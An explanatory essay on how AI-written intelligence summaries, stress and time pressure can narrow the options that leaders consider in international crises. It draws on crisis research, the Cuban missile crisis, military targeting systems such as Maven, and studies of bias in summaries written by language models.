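# How AI-Generated Information Affects Decision-Makers' Options and Escalation in Crises

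## Crises, option sets and the AI systems that brief decision-makers

In an international crisis, a state's leaders must respond quickly to a serious threat, and nearly everything they know about it reaches them second-hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps sort, summarize and assess that information. Research on crisis decisions, automated advice and rivalry between states is relevant to whether this software changes the options leaders see, and whether that makes conflict more likely.

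An invented case shows how the pieces connect. Satellites photograph two armoured brigades leaving their bases at night and driving towards a disputed border. At six in the morning the president on the other side of that border reads three lines, which an AI system has produced from a much larger pile of reports:

> Two armoured brigades have left garrison and are moving towards the border. The pattern matches preparation for an attack, with 80 per cent confidence. Forces must deploy within six hours to hold the river crossings.

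Every line of the summary may be accurate, but it omits two facts that were in the source reports. The same brigades exercised near the border last autumn, and no field hospital has moved with them this time. Without these facts, the president asks whether to send two divisions or three. Nobody suggests telephoning the other capital, waiting for the next satellite pass, or calling up reserves without moving them. Two divisions go forward. The neighbour, whose brigades really were on exercise, sees the divisions arrive and sends reinforcements. By evening, a second summary lists those reinforcements as further signs of an attack.

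An urgent summary that supports only one interpretation reduces the number of responses that decision-makers discuss. If they then act on the worst possibility, they alarm their adversary, whose reaction seems to confirm the first warning. This sequence is not inevitable. The president could have asked for the evidence against an attack, and a better system might have mentioned last autumn's exercise in the first line of its summary.

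### What makes a situation a crisis

Researchers still use the definition of crisis that the political scientist Charles Hermann gave in the late 1960s. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, he defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Each property comes in degrees, and Hermann drew the three as the dimensions of a cube. The cube's eight corners represent eight kinds of situation, and crisis is the corner where threat is high, time is short and surprise is complete.

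Hermann expected governments to decide differently if one of these properties changed. When the threat is high and unexpected but there is more time, officials can search for new responses, as Washington did in 1947 between Britain's notice that it would stop financing Greece and the launch of the Marshall Plan. When the threat is high and time is short but officials saw the situation coming, they use a plan they have already made. He called such decisions "reflexive" and expected them to come even faster than crisis decisions, because officials believe they have already thought the problem through.

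Short time in a crisis can mean days. Harry Truman took from a Sunday evening to a Friday morning in June 1950 to commit American ground troops to Korea, and about a week passed between John F. Kennedy's first meeting on the Cuban missiles in 1962 and his proclamation of a blockade. Hermann put both decisions near the short end of the scale, and noted that detecting a missile attack could leave even less time.

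Hermann expected that in a crisis the highest officials would make the decisions and skip the usual procedures. Because they would have little new information, they would rely on analogies with earlier events and on their existing beliefs about the other side's hostility, and they would tend to react too much or too little. He offered these as hypotheses and illustrated them with American cases. Later research on stress has tested some of them.

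Hermann defines a crisis by what decision-makers perceive, which may differ from what an all-knowing observer would see. A briefing can therefore strongly influence whether a situation becomes a crisis. In the invented case, the 80 per cent raises the perceived threat and the six hours shorten the perceived time, whatever the real figures are. A system could also make a crisis less likely by flagging the brigades' preparations a week earlier, which would remove the surprise and give decision-makers more time. (This is an inference from Hermann's definition, which is decades older than the technology.) Even early warning has a drawback in his scheme, though, because it can turn a crisis into a reflexive situation, in which decision-makers have a plan ready and little interest in alternatives.

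Michael Brecher, a political scientist who later helped to build a large dataset of international crises, kept threat as a condition but dropped surprise, since leaders can see a crisis coming. He required only that the time for response be finite, rather than short, and added that leaders must see a high probability of military hostilities. Hermann classed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 as reflexive rather than as a crisis, because the Soviets had been restricting traffic since January and an American general had proposed an airlift by early April. Under Brecher's definition, the blockade was a crisis. The most useful definition for studying AI and escalation falls between the two: a crisis is a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat, that leaves little time to respond and that usually comes as a surprise.

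### Options, escalation and summaries that point one way

An *option set* is the courses of action that decision-makers actually consider. The president in the invented case had at least five options available and considered two. *Escalation is* an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, or in readiness for it, whether or not anyone intends it. Sending two divisions to the border is therefore escalation, even if the president means it only as a precaution.

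The three lines on the president's screen are a *one-directional summary*, meaning that the selected evidence and wording all support a single reading of events or a single kind of response. Every statement in such a summary can be true, so checking its facts will not expose the problem. A tired staff officer can write one too, without any help from an AI system.

A *large language model* is an AI system trained on text that produces text such as summaries, assessments and recommendations. It may work alone or as part of an *AI decision-support system*, which is software that uses AI to sort, summarise or assess information, or to propose actions, for a human decision-maker. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that military versions can currently help users follow the situation, find patterns, make predictions and generate courses of action. They add that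 most such systems are still in research and development, though armed forces now field some of them.

A person who makes the final decision can still err by trusting the software more than its accuracy warrants or by rejecting its output when it is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

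### From the sensor to the leader

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them, Martin writes, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles. AI extends this delegation from the analyst to software, and can be used at several points between the sensor and the leader.

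The first stage is detection. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, while human operators interpret the results, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. AI's role at this stage is to filter what operators see. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. If the software works, operators will chase fewer false tracks, which matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But operators will also depend on the software to discard the right tracks.

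Software then combines the streams. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, fuses more than 150 data inputs into a single body of information for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). This process also selects information, in a way users can easily miss, because records that nobody has connected to the system are missing from what commanders see.

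A system may next *score* its findings. The president's "80 per cent" is an example, and the Pentagon has asked industry for missile-threat software that attaches a confidence score to each alert. A person or a language model then *summarises* the findings. Language models can condense reports, draft assessments and pick out trends for an analyst to correct.

Finally, software can propose options. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available forces and presenting a commander with options. This is the most direct way software can shape the option set, because discussion starts from the choices on the screen and, under time pressure, may not go beyond them.

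The assessment then goes through agency heads, advisers and briefers to a president or prime minister. There may be many of these people, and each can add the missing exercise or cut it out. The leader may be unable to tell which sentences an analyst wrote and which came from a model.

### Targeting: the documented use

The best-documented recent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. Staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads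 US Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Maven started in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Before the war, Kahn and colleagues note, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the later system with twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Besides the image recognition for which it first became known, Maven lets users ask questions in ordinary language. In April 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude supplied that function, Newsmax reported, though the Pentagon was ending the arrangement after a dispute over limits on the model's use.

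Maven's reach has since grown. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Using one system saves officers the time and work of reconciling several, but it may also remove a chance to notice when two systems give conflicting information.

These figures show speed and scale but not accuracy, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in the war. Other countries have also used such tools. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several systems that combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations.

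On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. AI's part in the strike is publicly known only in outline. The Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026, so the fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They said intelligence records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated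 information.

Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that no published account shows that software chose to strike the school by itself, and Cooper has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. If the officials are right, the wrong label came from people, the software passed it on, and the people who might have caught the error expected the software to catch it.

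### Missile warning and intelligence analysis

Missile-threat analysis is at an earlier stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to offer software for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", Military Times reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would have to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Its scored alerts could go to an analyst who takes part in each step, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows. The request is not evidence that such a system works or is in service.

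The CIA and Britain's MI6 were both using AI in 2024. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement for the first time, and that all its analytic platforms would contain "AI co-workers" within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the planned assistants will help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, and that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year. Ellis stressed that humans would still make the important decisions.

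CIA director John Ratcliffe has argued for haste, saying the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). These are officials describing their own programme. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder gives the subject of the machine-written report or mentions a policymaker who read it.

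### Advice to leaders: thin public evidence

Targeting software helps to choose what to hit after somebody has decided to fight, whereas a leader in a crisis has to decide whether to fight, wait, threaten or talk. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. We could therefore infer little from a good record in targeting about how well AI would help a leader in a crisis, and the failure at Minab does not show that an AI-written briefing would push a president towards war.

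Little is publicly known about that second task. Reporting on Maven's role against Iran covers what American forces struck and how quickly. Nobody has publicly established whether AI-written text played any part in President Trump's decision to attack, or which alternatives he was shown. Governments classify their crisis briefings, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that leaders do without such text. The CIA is putting drafting assistants into its analysts' software, so some of the output has probably reached more senior officials, but this is an inference from how agencies work, and no one outside them has observed it.

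Evidence is also missing for the possible benefits. Agahi proposes that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or recognise that a warning comes from a faulty sensor. Either check could stop a false alarm before it reached a leader. Until governments open their records, claims about how AI affects a leader's options have to rest on experiments with people who are not leaders, simulated crises, and older cases in which people wrote the summaries.

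## How stress and time pressure affect the search for options

Governments narrowed their choices in crises long before software could have played a part. Research since the 1960s suggests that stress tends to cut the search for options short. Most of the evidence comes from diplomatic archives and experiments with students. But a short search sometimes works well, and some governments have searched widely under great strain.

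### From perceived threat to choice

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1986) described the steps by which stress affects a decision. A leader sees an event as a threat to something he or she values, feels anxiety or fear, and finds some way of coping with it. The way of coping changes how the leader takes in and weighs information, which then shapes the choice.

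As in Hermann's definition of crisis, the threat depends on what the decision-maker perceives, and fear affects the decision only through how that person copes with it. Two equally frightened presidents can therefore decide very differently. When Harry Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and only then turned to the problem. George thinks such a defensive reaction can be useful because it gives a person time to recover, but a sudden crisis may not leave that time.

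Some ways of coping with stress damage the search for options. A leader may put off a hard decision by concluding that it isn't urgent, and so miss the chance to gather information or plan. If a deadline rules out delay, the leader may instead exaggerate the advantages of one option and play down those of the rest until the choice feels easy. George calls this "bolstering". It can make a leader rush to decide while there is still time to ask for more advice, and nervous or flattering subordinates make it worse. The result is *premature closure*, settling on an answer before examining the alternatives.

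Panic affects the search for options differently. The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "hypervigilance" for a state in which a person searches frantically, jumps from one option to another and grabs whatever promises immediate relief. That person may look at plenty of options without examining any of them properly, so counting the options discussed would not reveal the problem.

George also describes how acute stress affects thinking. People see fewer alternatives, and not necessarily the best ones. They fall back on solutions that worked before. They tolerate ambiguity less, so they stop searching early, and they pay less attention to side effects and long-term consequences. They also come to believe that they have hardly any choice themselves, while the opponent could still prevent the disaster.

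Some stress can improve decisions. Psychologists often draw the relation between stress and performance as an inverted U, in which some stress makes people more alert and improves their work, but stress beyond a threshold makes it worse. George warns that the curve's shape differs between people, and that one person's threshold differs between tasks and even between two attempts at the same task. Working in a group also changes the relation, depending on the group's leadership and habits. The curve therefore doesn't show how much strain a particular president can bear. It is also hard to refute, because a researcher without a separate measure of stress can place any good decision below the threshold and any bad one above it.

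In large organizations, a crisis can loosen bureaucratic routine and lead officials to search more widely than usual for options, if they have some time. When they have very little time, they tend to apply an existing contingency plan unchanged, even when the situation differs from the one it was written for. Secrecy makes this more likely because fewer outsiders examine the plan before the leader approves it.

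### What leaders wrote in 1914

The best-known attempt to find these effects in real decisions is Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965), which covers the weeks between the assassination at Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 and the outbreak of general war in early August. It uses diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Holsti expected that as stress rose, leaders would treat time as more important and think more about the immediate than the distant future. He also expected them to see fewer alternatives for themselves and more for their adversaries, and he expected the volume of messages to increase.

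Holsti used content analysis, which turns text into counts. Coders recorded each statement in the documents in which a leader treated time as a factor or described what some country could or could not do. Their reliability score was 0.87, where 1 means complete agreement. Holsti then divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly the same volume of documents, so the early periods cover many days and the late ones very few. For several of the hypotheses, he ranked the periods by how often a theme appeared and tested whether those from 29 July to 4 August ranked systematically higher than those from 27 June to 28 July.

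Holsti (1972) later summarized the results in *Crisis, escalation, war*, and they mostly matched what he had expected. Time pressure became more prominent, and leaders' attention shifted to immediate consequences. Leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit what they expected or wanted. They saw their own alternatives and their allies' as few and shrinking, but thought their adversaries were fairly free to act. Holsti concluded that leaders felt less and less responsible for their actions.

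In some of the telegrams, each leader named a way to keep the peace that depended on another government acting. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote that mediation could begin by any method Germany liked if Germany would "press the button". The Kaiser thought Grey need only tell France and Russia to hold off mobilizing. He also told the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster.

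Leaders' beliefs also created some of the time pressure. Holsti points out that no country in 1914 could cripple another with a sudden blow, but in the final week leaders increasingly thought that their potential enemies could and meant to. The documents show how quickly the mood changed, since the Kaiser had written on 28 July that every reason for war had disappeared.

Holsti's evidence on whether messages overloaded leaders is less complete. The volume of communication rose enormously, but he had no figure for how many messages are too many, a problem he discussed but did not solve. More telegrams could mean that leaders missed important ones, or that they were searching harder.

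A leader might also write "we have no choice" for effect. Holsti checked for this by reading the most private papers, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, and found much the same pattern. He also considered whether the Kaiser and the Tsar were bargaining, each trying to leave the other with the last chance to back down. Their generals pressed ahead with mobilization plans that allowed little variation, which persuaded him that neither monarch was merely bluffing.

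A harder objection is that the options may actually have disappeared. The political scientist Jack Levy analysed the same crisis in terms of leaders' interests and constraints. He concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, and that leaders had a little room to manoeuvre but faced tighter constraints as the crisis went on. If so, a statesman who wrote in August that he had few alternatives may have been right. Holsti's comparison of early and late periods cannot separate the effects of stress from those of constraints, because both increased together.

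Latouche (1972) makes a related complaint in *Holsti, Ole R., Crisis, Escalation and War*, a mostly admiring review of the book. He doubts that anyone can explain 1914 from the psychology of emperors and ministers without considering the wider political and economic conflicts. The documents from 1914 do not fit very well with a 1941 claim by the sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti cites, that governments always decide on war by careful calculation, long before the fighting starts. On 30 July, for example, the German chancellor was still urging Vienna to accept mediation.

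### The same method applied to 1898

Few people have repeated Holsti's count on another war, but Vanderelst did so in a 1969 master's thesis, *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making*, which covers the sixteen weeks before the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba. He coded 269 documents written by American decision-makers and sorted each statement about a country's alternatives into one of four categories.

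| What the statement claims | About American options | About Spanish options |
|---|---|---|
| More than one course is open (choice) | 22 (11%) | 18 (20%) |
| Only one course is possible (necessity) | 92 (45%) | 34 (37%) |
| Some course is impossible (closed) | 67 (33%) | 33 (36%) |
| Events are proceeding out of the actor's control (impotence) | 24 (12%) | 6 (7%) |
| Total | 205 | 91 |

American officials described the United States as having a choice only about half as often, proportionally, as they described Spain as having one. Roughly two-thirds of the statements about American options came from the last six weeks, and most of them said that only one course was left or that some course was closed. References to time rose from 24 in the two weeks before 12 March to 50 in the next two weeks. Only 59 of the 201 total references to time concerned the distant future.

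But the Americans did not see Spain's options widening as war approached. Four-fifths of what they wrote about Spain's alternatives described Spain as constrained too. Stewart Woodford, the American minister in Madrid, reported that the Spanish government would be overthrown if it conceded more. Leaders under stress can evidently recognize an opponent's difficulties, at least when a diplomat in that country explains them.

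American leaders may still have had an alternative to war. By 10 April Woodford was reporting that Spain had accepted the demand for a prompt armistice and might still yield on Cuban independence. President McKinley could have asked Congress for more time, but he advised force. Vanderelst thinks that patience could have secured Cuba's practical independence without a war, which would mean that American leaders overlooked or rejected that option. He also describes a Congress and a public eager to fight, so domestic politics may have done more than stress to rule out delay.

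### Experiments on stress and threat

An experimenter can vary stress while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with archival records. The psychologist Giora Keinan did this in 1987 with 101 undergraduates aged 20 to 40. They solved decision problems on a computer that recorded how they went through the possible answers. Some worked under the threat of electric shocks and others under no stress, and nobody had a time limit.

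The stressed students were significantly more likely to answer before they had looked at all the alternatives, and they jumped between them in a less orderly way. Whether they had any control over the source of stress made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was also related to how often they answered correctly.

Keinan's experiment is the clearest evidence that stress alone can cause premature closure, because the students had no deadline and so no need to save time. For a leader who reads an alarming summary, removing an artificial six-hour deadline might therefore not be enough to restore a proper search if the wording is still frightening. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve summaries. The students also had a complete list of answers in front of them, whereas a leader has to think of the alternatives first, and the experiment does not show how stress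 affects that.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organizations react to threat in a similar way. They take in less information, concentrate control in fewer people, and fall back on what they already know how to do. The thesis rests on a review of existing research, not a new experiment. In this account, rigidity can make things worse if the situation has changed, but the well-practised response may be exactly right for a familiar threat.

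Later tests have supported some of this. Gladstein and Reilly (1985), in *Group Decision Making under Threat*, put 24 groups through a management simulation. Threat reduced the information that the groups used, but it did not concentrate control among fewer people. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making under Stress*, found that people under stress became more receptive to information from others in the group, including those of lower status. So the idea that threat narrows the information groups use has somewhat better support than the idea that leaders under threat stop listening to their staff.

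A stressed leader who listens more readily to advisers will benefit if each brings different information, but will gain little if they have all read the same one-sided summary.

### When a short search works, and when stress does not shorten it

A narrow search for options can work better than a thorough one. *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (Johnston, Driskell and Salas, 1997) compared people trained to search systematically and review every alternative with people trained to look selectively and decide quickly. The quick, selective searchers did better in a simulated naval task that required them to identify contacts on a screen.

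Much of the difference comes from the task. A radar operator sorts contacts into known categories using clues on the screen, and a late answer may be useless, so a full review of the alternatives takes time and adds little. A president deciding how to respond to troop movements has no ready list of responses, and an hour's delay may do no harm. The result therefore applies much better to missile warning than to advising a leader. But some of a leader's decisions resemble the radar task, and insisting on a long list of options for all of them would be wrong.

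Evidence from business gives even weaker support to the idea that stress narrows the search. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to, to test whether they searched most carefully under moderate stress, as the inverted U implies. Of her four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered rose and then fell with stress, and that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08). On two other measures, executives under more stress searched more carefully. No measure of decision quality had an inverted-U relation to stress.

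Choosing where to build a factory takes months and does not threaten anyone's life, so Tait's most stressed executives may still have been on the rising side of the curve. She also relied on executives' self-reports. Her results count against extending the claim about acute crises to every decision made under pressure, but they do not refute the claim itself.

Brecher carried out the broadest check for states. He tested Israeli decision-making before and during the wars of 1967 and 1973 against 23 hypotheses that other researchers had drawn from the 1914 crisis, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. The hypotheses concerned how leaders process information, whom they consult, where they decide and which alternatives they consider. The Israeli evidence supported more than two-thirds of them.

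That is a respectable result for ideas taken from other countries and decades, but it covers only one state in two crises, and up to seven of the 23 hypotheses did not hold. The overall score is also weak evidence for any single hypothesis, so it does not mean that the claim that options narrow has two-thirds support.

Brecher also directed a series of detailed historical studies of crises, and the first four volumes had more reassuring findings. George reports that they covered cases from the Berlin blockade to the Middle East wars and the Soviet decisions on Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that in important respects decision quality held up or even improved. He adds that the historians had no direct measure of each leader's stress, so they could not easily tell moderate stress from acute stress. The good decisions may mean that leaders coped well with acute stress, or that their stress was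 only moderate.

### The options in the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the options that President Kennedy and his advisers considered changed almost from day to day. They first met about the crisis on 16 October, after American reconnaissance photographs had revealed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians do not have to rely only on participants' memories.

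| Date | Options under discussion |
|---|---|
| 16 October, morning | Bomb the missile sites; bomb airfields and anti-aircraft missiles as well; do both and add a blockade; invade |
| 16 October, evening | Approach Castro and Khrushchev politically; announce open surveillance and a blockade against further offensive weapons; attack Cuba |
| 17 October | Apply political pressure and give a warning, then strike if that fails; strike without warning; apply political pressure and give a warning, then impose a total naval blockade; invade to remove Castro |
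| 20 October | Kennedy chooses a blockade limited to offensive weapons and keeps an air strike ready |
| 27 October | Strike or invade within days; tighten the blockade; promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles leave; trade them for American missiles in Turkey |

On the first morning every option involved bombing or invasion, and a blockade was only an addition to an air attack. Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles. By that evening Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had described a blockade as a separate course between diplomacy and attack. The list for 17 October comes from a memorandum by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, who noted that the group had not definitely ruled out any of the four courses.

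The advisers then spent several days working on the choices, splitting into teams that wrote the cases for a blockade and for an air strike and criticized each other's papers. On 21 October the air force told Kennedy that it could not guarantee a strike would destroy all the missiles, which made that option much less attractive. He announced the blockade the next day. The final settlement used options that had barely come up in the first discussion. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months.

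Kennedy had time to do this because the Soviets did not know that Washington had found the missiles, so he could think for six days without having to respond in public. He said that December that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently. This is his own judgment of what he would have done, and it reflects well on his final choice, but it fits the tapes, in which the options he favoured on the first morning were all attacks.

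Time helped Kennedy's group find more options, but so did having advisers who disagreed and a procedure that made them write their disagreements down. The advisers were under strain. Sorensen later wrote that physical and mental fatigue could numb the good sense of "normally articulate men", and in 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of the group had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Colleagues noticed and took over their duties. The group still produced more options than it started with, so high stress does not always reduce the number of options.

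In his 1965 biography of Kennedy, Sorensen listed six courses the group had considered, including doing nothing and making a secret approach to Castro. That list is tidier and wider than what the group was considering on the first morning. Anyone who studied the crisis from memoirs alone could easily conclude that Kennedy had all six options from the start.

### How far students and archives stand in for leaders today

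Most of the experimental evidence comes from people who are not political leaders. Holsti and George warned in a 1975 review that few laboratory studies used problems as complicated as a policymaker's, that the participants were usually students, and that many experiments tested people alone, whereas policymakers have colleagues and staff. Experienced politicians have usually learned to handle pressure before reaching high office, which gives some reason to think the effect Keinan found would be smaller among leaders. But the threat of war is far worse than the electric shocks Keinan's participants were threatened with, so the effect could also be larger.

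Experience does not protect every leader from breaking down under stress. Stalin seems to have become depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941, and Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse when the Suez invasion failed in 1956. George argues that other people could see such breakdowns and step in. A leader who looks calm but has stopped considering alternatives is harder to spot, and there may be no record of the options that never came up.

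Archives record real leaders facing real stakes, but researchers must infer both the leaders' stress and their search for options from what people wrote down. The famous cases may also be unusual. Holsti raised this possibility when he planned to extend his work beyond 1914. He wrote that if later studies found the same pattern in only one crisis out of ten, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but a government would still have little reason to relax, given modern weapons.

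## How AI summaries distort evidence and urgency

A leader who stops searching for options early depends heavily on the first briefing. A language model that writes this briefing has to pick a few facts from many reports, shorten and order them, and often attach a number. Each step can change what the evidence seems to mean without adding a false statement. Researchers have measured several of these changes in studies of company filings, product reviews, medical papers and computer break-ins, but not warnings of war.

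### Five reports and two summaries

In the invented case of the two brigades, suppose that five reports had reached the system by six in the morning.

| Source | Report |
|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Two armoured brigades have left their bases and are driving towards the border. Cloud hides part of the road. The next pass is at eight. |
| Pattern-matching software | The movement is an 80 per cent match with earlier preparations for an attack. |
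| Army planning staff | If the brigades intend to cross the river, our forces must leave within six hours to hold the crossings. |
| Imagery analyst | No field hospital has moved with the brigades. An attack would probably need one. |
| Defence attaché in the neighbour's capital | The same brigades exercised near the border last autumn. Officers here expect another exercise, but I could not confirm the date. |

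The president's one-directional summary drew only on the satellite images, the software and the planners. It reported that the brigades were moving, that the pattern matched preparation for an attack with 80 per cent confidence, and that forces must deploy within six hours. The same five reports could have produced a balanced summary:

> Two armoured brigades are moving towards the border. This may be an attack, but the lack of a field hospital suggests it could be a repeat of last autumn's exercise. The next satellite pass is at eight. If it is an attack, forces must leave by noon to hold the crossings.

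The balanced summary is only twelve words longer, so lack of space does not explain the difference. It also omits details, including the cloud and the software's score, but it leaves both explanations possible.

The one-directional summary turns an 80 per cent match into 80 per cent confidence, although an exercise can closely resemble preparation for an attack. It also drops the planners' "if", which turns a conditional deadline into an instruction. The president never learns that the satellite will return in two hours, which would still leave four hours to act.

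### Missing caveats

Investors who rely on summaries of company filings have a similar problem. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary leads to the same judgment as the full text. They had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut each of 300 sections from large American companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of its length. Two other language models then used either the original or the summary to judge whether the company's outlook was bad, neutral or good.

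The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings. Some of these changes were noise, because the judging models also gave a different answer for 7.0% of the filings when they read the full text again. For transcripts of companies' calls with investors, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The researchers then broke the filings into single facts and separated the headline results from the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing ones back, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. Lost caveats therefore explain part of the problem, but restoring them did not reverse most of the changed judgments.

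The missing field hospital is a caveat of this kind. But some models' summaries of company filings made the companies look worse and others made them look better, so a government that switched models might get a different slant on the same reports. The readers in this experiment were also models, whereas a person might notice that a summary seemed too simple. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to keep the caveats reduced the rate of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%.

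### Incident summaries at Google

Security analysts write short summaries of computer break-ins for people who did not investigate them, which is probably the closest task to a crisis briefing that researchers have tested. For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 Google analysts and selected 50 real incidents. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each incident in two or three sentences from the investigators' notes. Analysts compared its summaries with those their colleagues had written at the time.

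They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They complained of missing details in the AI summary in 35% of comparisons and of factual errors in 42%, but criticised the facts in the human summary in only 4%.

Some of the mistakes would matter in a military warning. One AI summary omitted the reassuring finding that investigators saw no sign that anyone had used an exposed key. Another implied that a compromised machine was running a machine-learning model, which made the machine seem more important than it was. A third understated the danger by implying that defences had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. The researchers did not count exaggerations and understatements separately, so their results do not show a bias towards alarm.

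In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the AI summaries with relevant details or better coverage, often because the human summary had left something out. Analysts were evenly split between the AI and human versions for phishing and secret cryptocurrency mining, but they preferred the human version for 79% of malware incidents.

The best summaries were drafted by AI and edited by analysts. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons and rated them equal in another 11%. The editors reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts. They could do this because they had the full investigation file, years of experience and no emergency to handle, whereas a briefer at six in the morning may have much less time to check. One analyst also valued writing summaries from scratch as a chance to confirm that the investigation had followed every lead.

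### Reports that look complete

Gemini 1.5 Flash was already old when the study appeared. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, but their summaries can still look complete while missing most of the important numbers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 disaster reports by two DeepSeek V4 models with 121 by humanitarian organisations. The models worked from samples of up to 400 tweets a day, and other language models judged how well each report covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, damage and blocked roads.

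For Cyclone Idai in 2019, one judge scored the best group of machine reports and the professional reports almost equally, at 0.827 and 0.821 out of 1. The other three judges rated the professional reports higher. Across the three disasters with the most material, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4–11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day.

At least 85% of the figures in the models' reports also appeared in the tweets, so the models had not simply invented their numbers. But most official figures never appeared in the tweets. A model can therefore summarise its input faithfully and still mislead, if that input is already distorted. Officials described a similar gap in the data behind the Minab school strike.

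### Lost hedges and dissent

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models make broader claims than the research they summarize. They compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original papers, checking whether a summary applied a result to a whole group when the paper described only certain people, put a past finding into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

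ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. In a separate comparison on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in summaries by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

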